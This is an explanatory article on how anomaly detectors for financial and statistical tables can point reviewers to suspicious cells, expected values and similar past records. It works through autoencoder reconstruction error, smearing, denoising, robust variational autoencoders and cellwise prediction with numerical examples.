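# Explaining flagged records in tables: suspicious cells, expected values and similar past records

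## What a reviewer of a flagged record needs to know

Anomaly detection is the search for items in a data set that differ markedly from most of the others. Banks apply it to card payments, auditors to bookkeeping entries, and statistics offices to the figures that firms must report to them. Much of this data comes in tables. Each row is a record, such as one fund's holding of one security at the end of a month, and each entry in the row is a cell, such as the holding's currency or market value. The tables can be very large and contain very few known errors. *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Official Statistics* (Cagala, Hees and colleagues, 2021) uses a securities table from the Deutsche Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, with about 5 million rows and 110 features per row. About fifty of the rows, or 0.001%, are outliers.

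An anomaly detector is a model that scores how far each record departs from the patterns in the rest of the data, usually without learning from examples of past errors. The records with the highest scores, called flagged records, go to a human reviewer, who then has fewer records to check. Detectors measure this departure in quite different ways. Some give a record a high score when even its nearest neighbours, the records closest to it under a chosen measure of distance, are far away. Much work on financial tables uses an autoencoder instead.

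An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress a record and rebuild it. Its encoder turns the record into a shorter list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the record from that list. Because the list is too short to hold every detail, the network learns the regularities that most records share, for instance that a certain type of document usually goes with a certain ledger account. It then rebuilds records that follow these regularities almost exactly, but alters records that break them. The difference between a cell's reported value and its rebuilt value is the reconstruction error, and the sum or average of these errors over the columns is the record's anomaly score.

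Anomaly detection methods of all kinds usually produce one score per record and a ranking. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* by Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen (2023) quotes a complaint from ten years earlier that almost all algorithms stop there, without explaining to the user why a record deviates. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) still describes the basic task as assigning one score to each data point, but adds that detectors must increasingly give a reason as well.

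A single score gives the reviewer a reason to look at a record but doesn't show where in the record to look, and a fund holding can have more than a hundred columns. Two records may have the same score although one contains a single very unusual value and the other thirty slightly unusual ones, and these require different work. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026) stresses that auditors have limited time to review records, so they see only the top of the ranking.

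Many flagged records will be harmless. Cagala and colleagues tested an isolation forest on the Bundesbank's securities table. This detector scores a record as more unusual when fewer random cuts through the data are needed to separate it from the rest. Given a random pair of one known outlier and one ordinary record, it scored the outlier higher about 98% of the time. But its precision, the share of flagged records that are known outliers, averaged about 0.13% across thresholds, because ordinary records far outnumber outliers. Some of the other flagged records may contain errors that nobody had caught. Reviewers should still expect to reject most alerts, and they need enough information to do so quickly and safely.

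### The decisions that follow a flag

A reviewer can confirm a flagged value after checking it, correct it, ask whoever reported it, or dismiss the alert without further work. How much the reviewer needs to know depends on the action. To dismiss an alert, the reviewer needs only a good reason to think the oddity is harmless. To send an inquiry, the reviewer needs to identify a specific cell and what seems wrong with it, because a bank that learns only that one of its records "looks anomalous" has to recheck the whole row. Cagala and colleagues count more targeted requests to reporting agents among the main benefits of explanations. Correcting a value requires the most knowledge, because the reviewer must know which cell is wrong and what belongs there, and must have evidence for the correction from outside the model.

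Other fields make similar distinctions when cleaning data. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) describe a database of crystal properties that they extracted from published papers. The curators may accept a flagged value, repair it, hold it with a stated reason, give it less weight in later modelling, or reject it. They repair a value only once they have identified the error and verified the correction, and they reject one only when it breaks a hard physical law. A repair never overwrites the raw value, so anyone can reverse it later.

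Official statisticians make a related distinction between two kinds of checking rule, which they call edits. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) defines a hard edit as one that identifies an error, such as a code that does not exist in the official classification, and a soft edit as one that identifies a suspicious value that deserves investigation. An anomaly score, however high, is like a soft edit because it measures how far a value departs from a pattern, and true values often depart from patterns.

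### Errors, rare truths and fraud

A flagged record may contain a mistake, or it may be unusual but correct. The Bundesbank team found both kinds. In its interest-rate statistics, some spikes were rare business fluctuations that had been reported correctly. In its data on investment funds, the detector gave high scores to funds with large liabilities and unusual equity positions. Cagala and colleagues interpreted these more as economically unusual funds than as faulty reports, and an analyst of financial stability might want to see them.

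Tuning the detector cannot remove this ambiguity, because the detector uses only the table. Manoj and colleagues state that a model-based detector cannot tell an error from a real anomaly, so it should rank values for review and never delete them. In one of their cases, the software had recorded a value of 110 for a coefficient of cadmium telluride that describes how strongly the crystal's refractive index responds to an electric field. This was far above any published figure for the material, and the source paper gave 15.5. The "110" was the label of a crystal direction, which the software had recorded as a measurement. The size of the number was a good reason to check it, but finding out what had gone wrong required the source paper.

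Explanations therefore have different effects in the two cases. If the record contains an error, marking the right cell saves the reviewer from searching for it, and the expected value (what the model would have predicted for that cell) may point towards the correction. If the record is unusual but true, the mark still correctly identifies a rare value, but the expected value can mislead. A reviewer who accepts it replaces the true value with a more typical one and loses the information that made the record interesting. In this case it helps to show the reviewer a precedent, a real past record with the same oddity that somebody has already checked.

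Fraud further complicates the review because the person behind the record may want it to look normal. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes audit rules used in many countries. Its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, defines a misstatement as fraud if the underlying action was intentional and as error if it was not, but tables don't record intent. The IAASB also warns auditors that procedures that work well for finding error may fail to find fraud, and that managers can often manipulate the accounting records themselves.

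The type of anomaly can suggest whether a flagged record is an error or fraud. In *Detection of Anomalies in Large-Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017) distinguish global anomalies, in which a single value is rare, from local anomalies, in which every value is common but the combination is rare. The auditors and forensic accountants they consulted tended to associate global anomalies with error. Rules that look for rare single values also raise many false alarms over legitimate events such as reversed postings and year-end adjustments. Schreyer and colleagues say local anomalies carry a higher risk of fraud because perpetrators imitate regular activity to disguise what they do.

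Explanations that suit a typing error can mislead in a fraud case. When two ordinary ledger accounts form an irregular pair, neither cell is wrong by itself, so marking one of them is nearly arbitrary. The expected value shows how the entry departs from routine, but a reviewer should not change the entry to match, because the entry is evidence. Similar past records may wrongly reassure the reviewer if someone built the suspicious record to resemble them. Asking the reporter is usually the best way to resolve an error, but in a fraud case it may warn someone involved.

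Li and colleagues also point out that what users want to find, what the detector can find and what the explanation describes may be three different things, a problem that affects every use of explanations. In their example, a card company wants to catch fraud, but its detector flags only very high payments or payments in new places, and the explanation given for a flagged payment is that it took place at midnight. Such a reason can sound sensible to the reviewer even though it has nothing to do with how the detector produced the score.

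### The Bundesbank dashboard

Sattarov, Herurkar and Hees (2022), in *Explaining Anomalies using Denoising Autoencoders for Financial Tabular Data*, propose a screen that answers the reviewer's questions one after another. The work comes from the Bundesbank, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University, and it deals expressly with anomalies that are reporting errors. Fraud is outside its aim. The framework answers three questions:

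- Which records are anomalies?
- Why is this record an anomaly?
- What should the reporter have entered instead?

The system uses a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to restore clean records from deliberately damaged copies. It flags the records with the highest total scores. To show why a record was flagged, it gives each cell a confidence between 0 and 1 that the cell contains an error, calculated from that cell's reconstruction. The reconstructed record provides the expected values.

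The screen shows the flagged record as a single row, with suspicious cells in shades of red. A bar above each column shows the confidence that the cell is wrong. The expected record is directly below the flagged one and gives the model's value for every column. Below that are the five closest records from the original data. All seven rows share the same columns, so the reviewer can choose a suspicious cell and read down to see the reported value, the expected value and the values in the five similar records.

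The published example comes from a public data set on 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan in 2005. Each record has 23 columns, including six PAY columns that give the client's repayment status month by month. In these columns, −1 means that the client paid on time, and a positive number is the number of months of delay. The flagged record has −1 in five of the PAY columns and 6 in PAY5, where the model expects −1. None of the five neighbours has a value above 0 in that column. A reviewer who knows the data can also reason that a client who paid on time in one month cannot be six months behind in the next.

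The same example shows why the screen needs coloured cells as well as the expected record. The expected record differs from the reported one in 14 of the 23 columns, including all 13 amounts of money, but arrows in the published figure mark only four true errors. A reviewer who treated every expected value as a correction would overwrite at least ten correct cells. Reviewers would have only the colours and bars to guide them, because the arrows are for readers of the paper.

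Sattarov and colleagues claim that this compact display saves screening time and reduces human error in quality checks. Both claims are plausible, but the paper reports no study with reviewers. Its experiments measure how well the model finds errors and estimates the original values, not whether people decide faster or better when they use the display. Sattarov, Herurkar and Hees (2023) repeat both claims in a Bundesbank technical report with the same title, also without such a study.

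### A running example: one misreported holding

A smaller record, modelled on a real case from the Bundesbank, lets the reader follow the calculations by hand. In that case, Cagala and colleagues used Shapley values to find which columns were responsible for the high anomaly score of a securities holding. Shapley values come from game theory, where they were first used to divide a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. Here the columns are the players and the anomaly score is the payoff. One adds the columns to the model one at a time, notes how much each changes the score, and repeats this for every possible order. A column's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders.

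Three columns stood out: the holding's market value, its nominal or book value, and its raw value (the book value as originally reported, for instance in the original currency). Business experts confirmed that the holding was anomalous and traced the problem to the raw value alone. The method had attributed the anomaly to all three columns because they are correlated, which Cagala and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of the approach.

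The simplified version keeps those three columns and standardises them, so that 0 is a column's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Each pair of columns has a correlation of 0.9. The true record is 0 in all three columns, but the bank misreports the raw value as 4.

| | Raw value | Market value | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reported record | 4 | 0 | 0 |

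The correlation reveals the error. If a holding's raw value really were 4, its market value and nominal value should each be around 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, but both are 0. In a record of (4, 4, 4), the raw value would be just as extreme, but the other two columns would be consistent with it, and the most likely explanation would be a very large holding that the bank reported correctly. Such holdings do occur. Even if the raw values followed a normal curve, about 6 in every 100,000 would lie four or more standard deviations from the average, or about 300 in a table of 5 million rows.

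The raw value in the reported record could also be right, with the other two values both far too low. This is less likely because it requires two errors instead of one, but the table alone cannot rule it out. Because the example comes with its true values, we know that a good explanation would mark only the raw value and give an expected value near 0. It would also show past holdings whose market and nominal values are close to average, so that the reviewer can see what raw values usually go with them.

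## Marking suspicious cells from reconstruction error

An autoencoder produces a reconstruction error for each cell before the errors are summed, so getting the separate errors takes no extra computation, and the largest ones suggest which cells to check. Cagala and colleagues give the example of a record where the network reproduces every field except two. It returns euro instead of pounds sterling, and a different instrument code from the reported one. A reviewer would start with those two fields. The method's main weakness is that one wrong cell also raises the errors of correct cells around it.

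### From a table to a confidence for each cell

A neural network works with numbers, so categories must first be converted to numbers. The usual method, one-hot encoding, replaces a categorical column with one new column per category, and puts a 1 under the reported category and a 0 under all the others. When Sattarov and colleagues encode the Taiwanese credit-card table this way, it grows from 23 columns to 160.

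Columns with many rare categories make the encoded table very wide and mostly empty. Cagala and colleagues got better detection and shorter running times when they encoded only the most frequent categories and pooled the rest, or when they grouped categories, for example countries by region. Both methods limit the explanation. For example, a network that receives only "Europe" cannot mark a holding that names Belgium instead of Austria. Hashing, which uses a formula to assign categories to a fixed number of columns, limits the explanation even more, because different categories can share a column and nobody can translate the output back. It also gave the worst detection in their tests.

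Numerical columns need a common scale, or the column with the largest amounts will dominate. Sattarov and colleagues standardise each one, as in the running example. This step determines which errors will later count as large. A single absurd value in the training table can inflate a column's standard deviation so much that an ordinary mistake is only a small fraction of it. Taking logarithms helps with skewed columns, and Cagala and colleagues did so for their interest-rate data. They also tried cutting off large values at a fixed limit in the investment-fund data, but this removed real outliers as well.

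The network then learns to reproduce the encoded records. For the credit-card table, the encoder reduces 160 inputs to 128 numbers and then to 64, and the decoder reverses these steps. Training reduces a loss with one term per column. For a numerical column, the term is the squared difference between the true and rebuilt values. For a categorical column, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true category. The softmax function computes these probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each output for that column and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

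After training, the network rebuilds the flagged record, and two formulas turn the comparison into a confidence that a cell is wrong. For a categorical cell:

confidence = 1 − (softmax probability of the reported category)

For a numerical cell:

confidence = 1 − exp(−(reported value − rebuilt value)²)

The record's anomaly score is the sum of these confidences over all its cells. If the network gives pounds sterling a probability of 0.03, a cell reporting that currency gets a confidence of 0.97. A numerical cell gets 0.22 if it is half a standard deviation from its rebuilt value, 0.63 at one standard deviation and 0.98 at two.

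Neither formula estimates how often cells with a given confidence are wrong, so the term "confidence" is misleading. Suppose a column has 20 equally common categories that are unrelated to anything else in the table. Even the best possible network can only give each category a probability of 0.05, so every cell in the column gets a confidence of 0.95, whether it is right or wrong. The numerical formula levels off, so errors of 3 and 30 standard deviations both get a confidence of almost 1. As a result, a record with ten cells that are each off by half a standard deviation scores 2.2 and ranks above a record with a single, very large error, which scores about 1.

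### Choosing a threshold

Sattarov and colleagues set no threshold for cells and leave the judgement to the reviewer. A system that issues yes-or-no flags needs one. Without labelled errors, the practical choice is to flag a fixed share of values, based on how many reviewers have time to check.

Fajt Mayer, Quaratino and Cordero Romero (2024), in *Variational autoencoders for multivariate time-series outlier detection*, take this approach at the European Central Bank, for the monthly balance sheets of about 2,850 banks. Their variational autoencoder's encoder produces a probability distribution instead of the single list of numbers that an ordinary one produces. To compare cut-offs, they planted artificial errors in test data and flagged the values with the largest reconstruction errors. Besides precision, they measured recall, the share of planted errors that the model flagged.

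| Values flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Top 0.65% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Together these figures imply that roughly 0.7% of the values were planted errors, so the middle cut-off nearly matched the true share. With real data nobody knows that share in advance, and a cut-off that is somewhat too strict can miss many errors, while one that is somewhat too loose can flag many correct values. The test was also easy because the ordinary values differed from the previous month's by at most 10%.

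Fajt Mayer and colleagues then multiply each error by 1 + 100*a*², where *a* is a normalised measure of the value's share of its country's total bank assets. When *a* is 0.1, the error doubles. This directs national central banks to the discrepancies that matter most, but a reviewer who sees only the resulting mark cannot tell how much of it comes from the value being odd and how much from its size.

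A single threshold for all columns will mark cells in unpredictable columns far too often. One could instead give each column its own limit, based on its usual errors in correct records. Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (2008), derive such limits for sensors in industrial plants. They warn that these limits cannot identify the faulty sensor, because a fault in one sensor also affects the scores of the others.

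### How one wrong cell makes correct cells look wrong

The running example shows how this happens. The simplest autoencoder for its three columns is a linear model that compresses each record to a single number. Since all pairs of columns have the same correlation, the best single number is in effect the average of the three values, and the model fills every column with that average. This preserves 93% of the variation in the table and rebuilds a record such as (4, 4, 4) exactly. The misreported holding's values average 1.33.

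| | Raw value | Market value | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuilt | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Squared error | 7.11 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Confidence | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The average includes the wrong 4 and is used to reconstruct all three columns, so the two correct cells together receive a third of the total squared error. Any threshold below 0.83 marks them both. Separate limits for each column would not help here, because the error in each column has a standard deviation of about 0.26 in ordinary records, and an error of 1.33 is about five times that.

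In this model, a misreport always leaves two thirds of its size as error in its own column and one third in each of the others. The squared errors therefore keep a ratio of 4 to 1 however large the misreport is, but the confidences move closer together as it grows:

| Size of the misreport | Confidence for the wrong cell | Confidence for each correct cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
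| 4 | 0.999 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

With a threshold of 0.5, a misreport of 2 flags only the misreported cell, while a misreport of 4 flags three cells. Larger errors are easier to detect but harder to locate, so within a single record it is safer to rank numerical cells by squared error than by confidence.

Process engineers have known for decades that an error in one column can spread to the scores of others, and they call this smearing. When an alarm goes off in a plant, they often draw a contribution plot, a bar chart that divides the alarm score among the sensors. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) traces smearing to the step of compressing the measurements and expanding them again, which mixes faulty values with correct ones. The amount of smearing depends on how many components the model keeps. In a well-fitted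 model, it is greatest between correlated columns, which are also the columns that make an error detectable.

Alcala and Qin prove that ranking cells by plain squared error is not guaranteed to put the wrong cell first, even when a single sensor is faulty and there is no noise. In their example, a model of three columns keeps two components, which leaves only one direction in which errors can appear. Every faulty record therefore splits its squared error among the columns in the same proportions, whichever column is at fault. If the first column gets 64% of the error, the second 25% and the third 11%, the first column has the largest error even when only the third is wrong, however large the fault.

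Alcala and Qin's alternative measures how far the total squared error would fall if one could set a single cell to any value. In the running example, the total is 10.67. Changing the raw value to 0 removes all of it, whereas the best change to the market value, from 0 to 2, only lowers the total to 8. For a single error that is large compared with normal variation, they prove that no correct cell can score higher than the wrong one, though ties are possible. In their three-column model, changing any one of the cells can remove the whole error, so all three get the same score. They also simulated 2,000 random faults in a system of six sensors. Among the faults that the squared error detected, the plain method identified the right sensor 78% of the time and the alternative 91%. Liu (2012), in *Fault diagnosis using contribution plots without smearing effect on non-faulty variables*, uses methods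 for missing data to derive a contribution plot in which the fault doesn't affect the correct columns.

Two errors in one record are much harder to locate. If the bank misreports both the raw value and the market value as 4, the record is (4, 4, 0) and the model rebuilds every cell as 2.67. The largest reconstruction error is then in the nominal value, the only correct cell. In simulations with two faulty sensors, Van den Kerkhof and colleagues found that plain squared reconstruction errors identified the faulty pair in at most 7% of cases. Looking for the most extreme standardised values, without any model, worked better overall than any of the three contribution methods they tested.

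That result partly reflects the simulated faults, which pushed sensors away from their normal readings. A check for extreme values cannot find a wrong cell that looks ordinary. If the true holding is (4, 4, 4) and the bank reports (0, 4, 4), the wrong cell is the only one with an average value. One of the three contribution methods has the same limitation, because it multiplies each cell's error by its standardised value. For (4, 0, 0), it identifies the wrong cell because both correct cells score 0. For (0, 4, 4), the wrong cell scores 0 and each correct cell scores 5.33.

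### Training a network to repair damaged records

A denoising autoencoder is trained to avoid smearing. An ordinary autoencoder is trained to return (4, 0, 0) when it receives (4, 0, 0), and the closest it can get is the average. To train a denoising autoencoder, one takes a clean record such as (0, 0, 0), corrupts it to (4, 0, 0), and penalises the network for any difference between its output and the clean record. After many such examples, the network tends to discount a cell that disagrees with the columns it normally moves with. If it learned this perfectly, it would rebuild the misreported holding as (0, 0, 0), giving confidences of 1.000 for the raw value and 0 for the two correct cells.

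Only a non-linear network can do this fully. A linear model gives the raw value the same weight whatever the other cells contain, so it cannot accept a 4 in (4, 4, 4) and ignore it in (4, 0, 0). Denoising doesn't solve the problem of two matching errors either. If both 4s in (4, 4, 0) are errors, even a very good network would probably change the correct 0, because one error is a simpler explanation than two.

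Sattarov and colleagues damage each record in randomly chosen columns, from one column up to half of them. They add random noise to numbers, with a spread of three to five times the column's standard deviation. They replace a category with another from the same column, or change a character to create a nonexistent code, as a typing error would. They found it hard to set the right amount of damage. The network does not learn to repair cells if there is too little, but too much trains it to make repairs at the expense of rebuilding clean cells accurately, which produces false flags.

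They therefore propose a loss that weighs the two tasks separately:

loss = *w* × (loss on corrupted cells) + (1 − *w*) × (loss on clean cells)

A fixed weight *w* was also hard to choose, so training draws it at random from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution. This distribution favours values near 0 and 1, with about 41% of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9. Training therefore alternates between phases that mostly reward repairing and phases that mostly reward faithful copying. The benefit is uncertain, because the weighted loss slightly improved the cell flags on the credit-card data but made them worse on a Bundesbank table of fund holdings with real errors.

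Denoising helped much more than the special loss. Sattarov and colleagues believe this is because denoising reduces the spread of error to neighbouring cells. The arithmetic above supports this, although they did not measure the spread directly. The denoising network also had an advantage on the public tables, because the test errors were generated in the same way as the damage in its training data. On the real errors in the holdings table, no model reached an average precision of 0.1 out of 1 in finding wrong cells. The network did best on that table when it was trained on both artificial damage and past errors that the Bundesbank had corrected.

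### Training data that contains errors

The examples so far have assumed that the model learned from clean records, but an institution often trains on the same data it wants to check, errors included. Squared error gives records with large errors great weight. In the running example, an ordinary record contributes about 0.2 to the loss of the one-number model, while the misreported holding contributes 10.67, as much as 53 ordinary records. The model can therefore reduce its loss efficiently by learning to reproduce the errors.

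Suppose that a slightly larger linear model compresses each record to two numbers instead of one, and that 3% of its training records have a raw value that is 4 too high or 4 too low. The first number still captures what the three columns have in common. The errors are the largest remaining source of variation, so the second number captures how far the raw value departs from the other two, instead of the finer detail it could have captured in clean data. The model therefore rebuilds (4, 0, 0) exactly, and all three confidences are 0.

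Repeated errors are more dangerous in this respect than errors scattered over many columns, because they form a pattern. Cagala and colleagues note that reporting errors can be highly correlated within a group of related records, such as those from one bank. If a bank fills in the same field wrongly every month, the model may eventually learn to treat the error as normal. Contamination also varies greatly between tables. In the investment-fund table, 5% of the rows are outliers, thousands of times the share in the securities table described earlier.

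Sattarov and colleagues tested the effect by training ordinary autoencoders with and without the anomalies. The network trained on clean data ranked anomalous records better on all three public tables, but the two did about equally well on the real holdings. They advise training on the corrected version of past data, wherever one exists, instead of retraining from scratch on each new delivery. A denoising autoencoder needs clean data just as much, because it learns to restore the records it was trained to treat as clean. If (4, 0, 0) is among those records, the network learns to preserve the error.

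Partial cleaning can help where no corrected version exists. For the interest-rate statistics, Cagala and colleagues removed data points more than three standard deviations from the average before training, and detection improved. This rule catches only extreme single values, so odd combinations of ordinary values remain. It also removes rare values that banks reported correctly, so the trained model may well flag the next correct spike. As another precaution, Fajt Mayer and colleagues never gave the decoder more layers than the encoder, because an overly powerful decoder can learn the noise and anomalies in its training data.

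### Anomalies that the network rebuilds too well

Reconstruction error can miss abnormal records even when the training data is clean. The method assumes that a network which has learned only normal records will rebuild abnormal ones badly, but Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this can be false. A linear autoencoder perfectly rebuilds any combination of its components, however large, so a record can be very far from the normal data and still have an error of 0. In the running example, (40, 40, 40) and (4, 4, 4) both have an error of 0. A bank that reported all three amounts in the wrong unit could produce a record much like (40, 40, 40), and the screen would show no suspicious cell.

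Non-linear networks can fail in the same way. Many use units called ReLUs, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, no further units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear model there. Bouman and Heskes trained small networks on artificial two-column tables and found areas where the error was lower than for many normal records, both well outside the data and between two separate clusters of normal records. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, largely prevented the low errors outside the data but not those between clusters.

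These failures are hard to notice. In tests on images of handwritten digits, they appeared or disappeared depending on the network's random starting weights, and sometimes from one round of training to the next. Good results on familiar errors are therefore weak evidence that the network will catch an unfamiliar one. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for these failures by decoding points from the compressed space into artificial records, then looking for records that the network rebuilds almost perfectly although they resemble nothing in the data.

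*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes both this failure and its opposite. Suppose that one group of records varies only in column A and another only in column B. A linear model that can rebuild both groups can also rebuild every mixture of them, such as a record with high values in both columns, which belongs to neither group. A non-linear network could rebuild the two groups but not the mixtures, but ordinary training does not encourage this, because the loss covers only records in the data. A network with too little capacity may instead keep only what the groups share, so that correct records in each group get large errors and are falsely flagged.

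Their remedy extends denoising. The loss still penalises the rebuilt record's distance from the clean one, but it adds a penalty if the rebuilt record lies within a set margin of the damaged input. This margin grows with the damage. For (4, 0, 0), a damaged copy of (0, 0, 0), the damage has size 4. The averaged answer (1.33, 1.33, 1.33) lies 2.31 from the clean record and 3.27 from the damaged one. If the margin equals the damage, the second distance is 0.73 too short, so the loss is 2.31 + 0.73 = 3.04. With a margin of zero, the method is an ordinary denoising autoencoder.

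On Arrhythmia, a medical table, this raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 60.0% for the best earlier method to 67.7%. A second network that repeated the procedure on the compressed records brought it to 70.8%. These scores are for whole records and don't show whether the right cells had the largest errors. Yamaç and colleagues used a validation set with known anomalies to choose which version of each network to keep, but many institutions have few known anomalies. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the kinds of damage used in training, so a network trained on typing errors may still reproduce a value in the wrong unit.

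Masked-cell training more directly prevents the network from copying a wrong value to its output. It hides some cells of each record and trains the network to fill them in from the rest. When Yamaç and colleagues tried masking on handwritten digits, it lowered the F1 score from 0.780 to 0.766 on its own, but raised it from 0.808 to 0.815 when added to their full method. These figures may not carry over to tables, where a hidden cell often has no close substitute, whereas a hidden pixel has similar pixels around it.

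Hiding a cell also does not stop an error elsewhere in the record from distorting its predicted value. If we hide the market value of the misreported holding, the best linear prediction from a raw value of 4 and a nominal value of 0 is about 1.9. This is further from the correct value of 0 than the autoencoder's 1.33, and it raises the confidence that the market value is wrong from 0.83 to 0.97, even though it is correct.

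## Marking suspicious cells by probability, prediction and Shapley values

Whether a cell looks wrong depends on the other cells in its record, and *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) points out that some of those may be wrong themselves. Three alternatives to ranking cells by reconstruction error answer different questions about a flagged record:

- A robust variational autoencoder estimates how likely it is that a cell is clean.
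- Predicting each cell from the others shows how well it fits the rest of the record.
- Shapley values show how much each column raised the detector's score.

Shapley values explain the detector, while the probability and prediction methods explain the record. Li and colleagues treat these as separate tasks. Feng (2023), in *PARs*, argues that users need an explanation of the record because they must decide what to do about it, and that a complex detector's logic is much harder to describe correctly than what is odd about the data.

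### The probability that a cell is clean

*Robust Variational Autoencoders for Outlier Detection and Repair of Mixed-Type Data* (Eduardo, Nazábal and colleagues, 2020) directly estimates the probability that a cell is an error, whereas the confidence formulas for reconstruction error give a number between 0 and 1 that is not a probability. The model assumes that every cell comes from one of two distributions. A clean cell comes from a distribution that the network predicts from the compressed record, and an outlier cell comes from a vague distribution that does not depend on the record. For a numerical column, the outlier distribution is a normal distribution around the column's average, with twice the column's spread. For a categorical column, it gives every category the same probability.

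The formula compares how well the two distributions account for the reported value:

clean probability = sigmoid(log(*p*<sub>clean</sub> / *p*<sub>outlier</sub>) + log(*a* / (1 − *a*)))

Here *p*<sub>clean</sub> and *p*<sub>outlier</sub> are the two distributions' densities at the reported value, or their probabilities if the value is a category. The number *a* is the share of cells expected to be clean before seeing the data. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>), turns any number *t* into one between 0 and 1. The full method also averages the log ratio over the encoder's distribution of compressed records.

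Suppose the model predicts a raw value of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.384, as the other two columns do in the running example. The outlier distribution has a variance of 4, and *a* is 0.95, so the second term is log(19) = 2.94. For a reported value of 1.0, the clean density is 0.035 and the outlier density is 0.176. The log ratio is −1.62, so the two terms sum to 1.33 and the clean probability is 0.79.

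| Reported value | Log ratio | Clean probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | −1.62 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | −5.70 | 0.06 |
| 4 | −50.6 | practically 0 |

A value of 1.0 is five times as likely under the outlier distribution as under the clean one, but the initial odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a clean cell outweigh this. The probability passes 0.5 at 1.19, about 3.1 standard deviations from the expected value. This threshold falls to 1.9 standard deviations if *a* is 0.5 and rises to 4.2 if *a* is 0.999. Nobody knows the true share of clean cells in advance, so a reviewer should not take the result literally.

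Eduardo and colleagues tried values of *a* from 0.2 to 0.99. Detection generally improved as *a* increased, but declined slightly close to 1. They measured detection by average precision, which depends only on how the cells are ranked, so their tests do not show whether cells with a clean probability of 0.8 are clean 80% of the time.

The formula's main advantage is that its results are comparable between numbers and categories, unlike raw likelihoods. The likelihood of a number is a density, which depends on the scale and has no upper limit. In the running example, a raw value exactly as expected has a density of 1.04. If the model could predict the column to within 0.01 standard deviations, that density would be about 40. The likelihood of a category is a probability, which never exceeds 1. Eduardo and colleagues note that numerical columns therefore often dominate a record's score when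 the score is a sum of log-likelihoods. A ratio of two densities for the same value, or of two probabilities, does not depend on the scale.

The ratio also corrects a fault of the softmax confidence, which was 0.95 for every cell in a column with 20 equally common, unrelated categories. The network and the outlier distribution both give each category a probability of 0.05, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the clean probability stays at the initially assumed 0.95. This probability falls below 0.5 only if the network gives the reported category a probability below about 0.0026.

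Training also multiplies each cell's influence on the network by its clean probability, so likely outliers have little effect. It alternates between updating the network and recalculating the probabilities with the formula. Eduardo and colleagues also tried a second network to predict the probabilities, but this generally worked worse, possibly because a table contains too few outliers to learn from. The weighting helps only if errors look unlikely while the network is still learning, which may not be true of repeated errors.

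Eduardo and colleagues tested their robust autoencoder on four public tables with artificial errors in up to 10% of the cells. It found wrong cells about as well as a set of separate networks that each predicted one column from the others, and better than the remaining methods. The separate networks were much slower and needed labelled errors for tuning, whereas the autoencoder needed no labels. They calculated average precision for each column separately, so these results do not test comparisons between columns. Indirect evidence for such comparisons comes from the finding that adding up the logarithms of the clean probabilities identified anomalous records better than adding up raw log-likelihoods.

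With this method, a wrong cell can still affect the others, because the encoder reads the whole record. If the network rebuilt the misreported holding as the averaging model does, the expected market value would be 1.33, and the correct value of 0 would have a clean probability of only 0.19. In an extension, Eduardo and colleagues replace cells that look wrong with column averages and run the record through the network again.

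### Predicting each cell from the others

Another method fits a separate model for each column to predict its value from all the other columns. In the running example, the best linear prediction for any column is 0.474 times the sum of the other two, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.384 in ordinary records.

| | Raw value | Market value | Nominal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 4 | 0 | 0 |
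| Predicted | 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Distance in standard deviations | 10.4 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The wrong cell is clearly the worst, but a limit of three standard deviations would mark all three. With linear predictions and a single large error, no correct cell can be further off than the wrong one, though ties are possible. It is therefore reasonable to treat the worst cell as the likely culprit and rescore the others without it:

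1. Predict every cell from the others and divide its error by the usual size of that error.
2. If the worst cell exceeds the limit, flag it and hide it.
3. Predict the remaining cells from the visible ones only, and repeat until none exceeds the limit.

In the example, the first round hides the raw value. The nominal value then predicts a market value of 0.9 × 0 = 0, which is what the bank reported, and the market value predicts the nominal value equally well. The scores of both correct cells drop from 4.9 to 0, and only the raw value remains flagged.

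The usual error has to change when a cell is hidden, because predictions from fewer columns are less precise. Here it rises from 0.384 to 0.436. If the columns are numerical and roughly normally distributed, one correlation matrix provides the predictions and errors for every combination of hidden cells. Otherwise, this requires a network trained to predict from incomplete records.

Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche (2016), in *Detecting Deviating Data Cells*, developed a widely applicable version for large tables. Much older work on outliers looks for whole bad rows and assumes most rows are clean. If a share *ε* of cells is wrong at random and a record has *d* columns, the share of records with at least one wrong cell is 1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*d*</sup>. With 1% wrong cells and the 110 columns of the Bundesbank's securities table, 67% of records would have at least one wrong cell.

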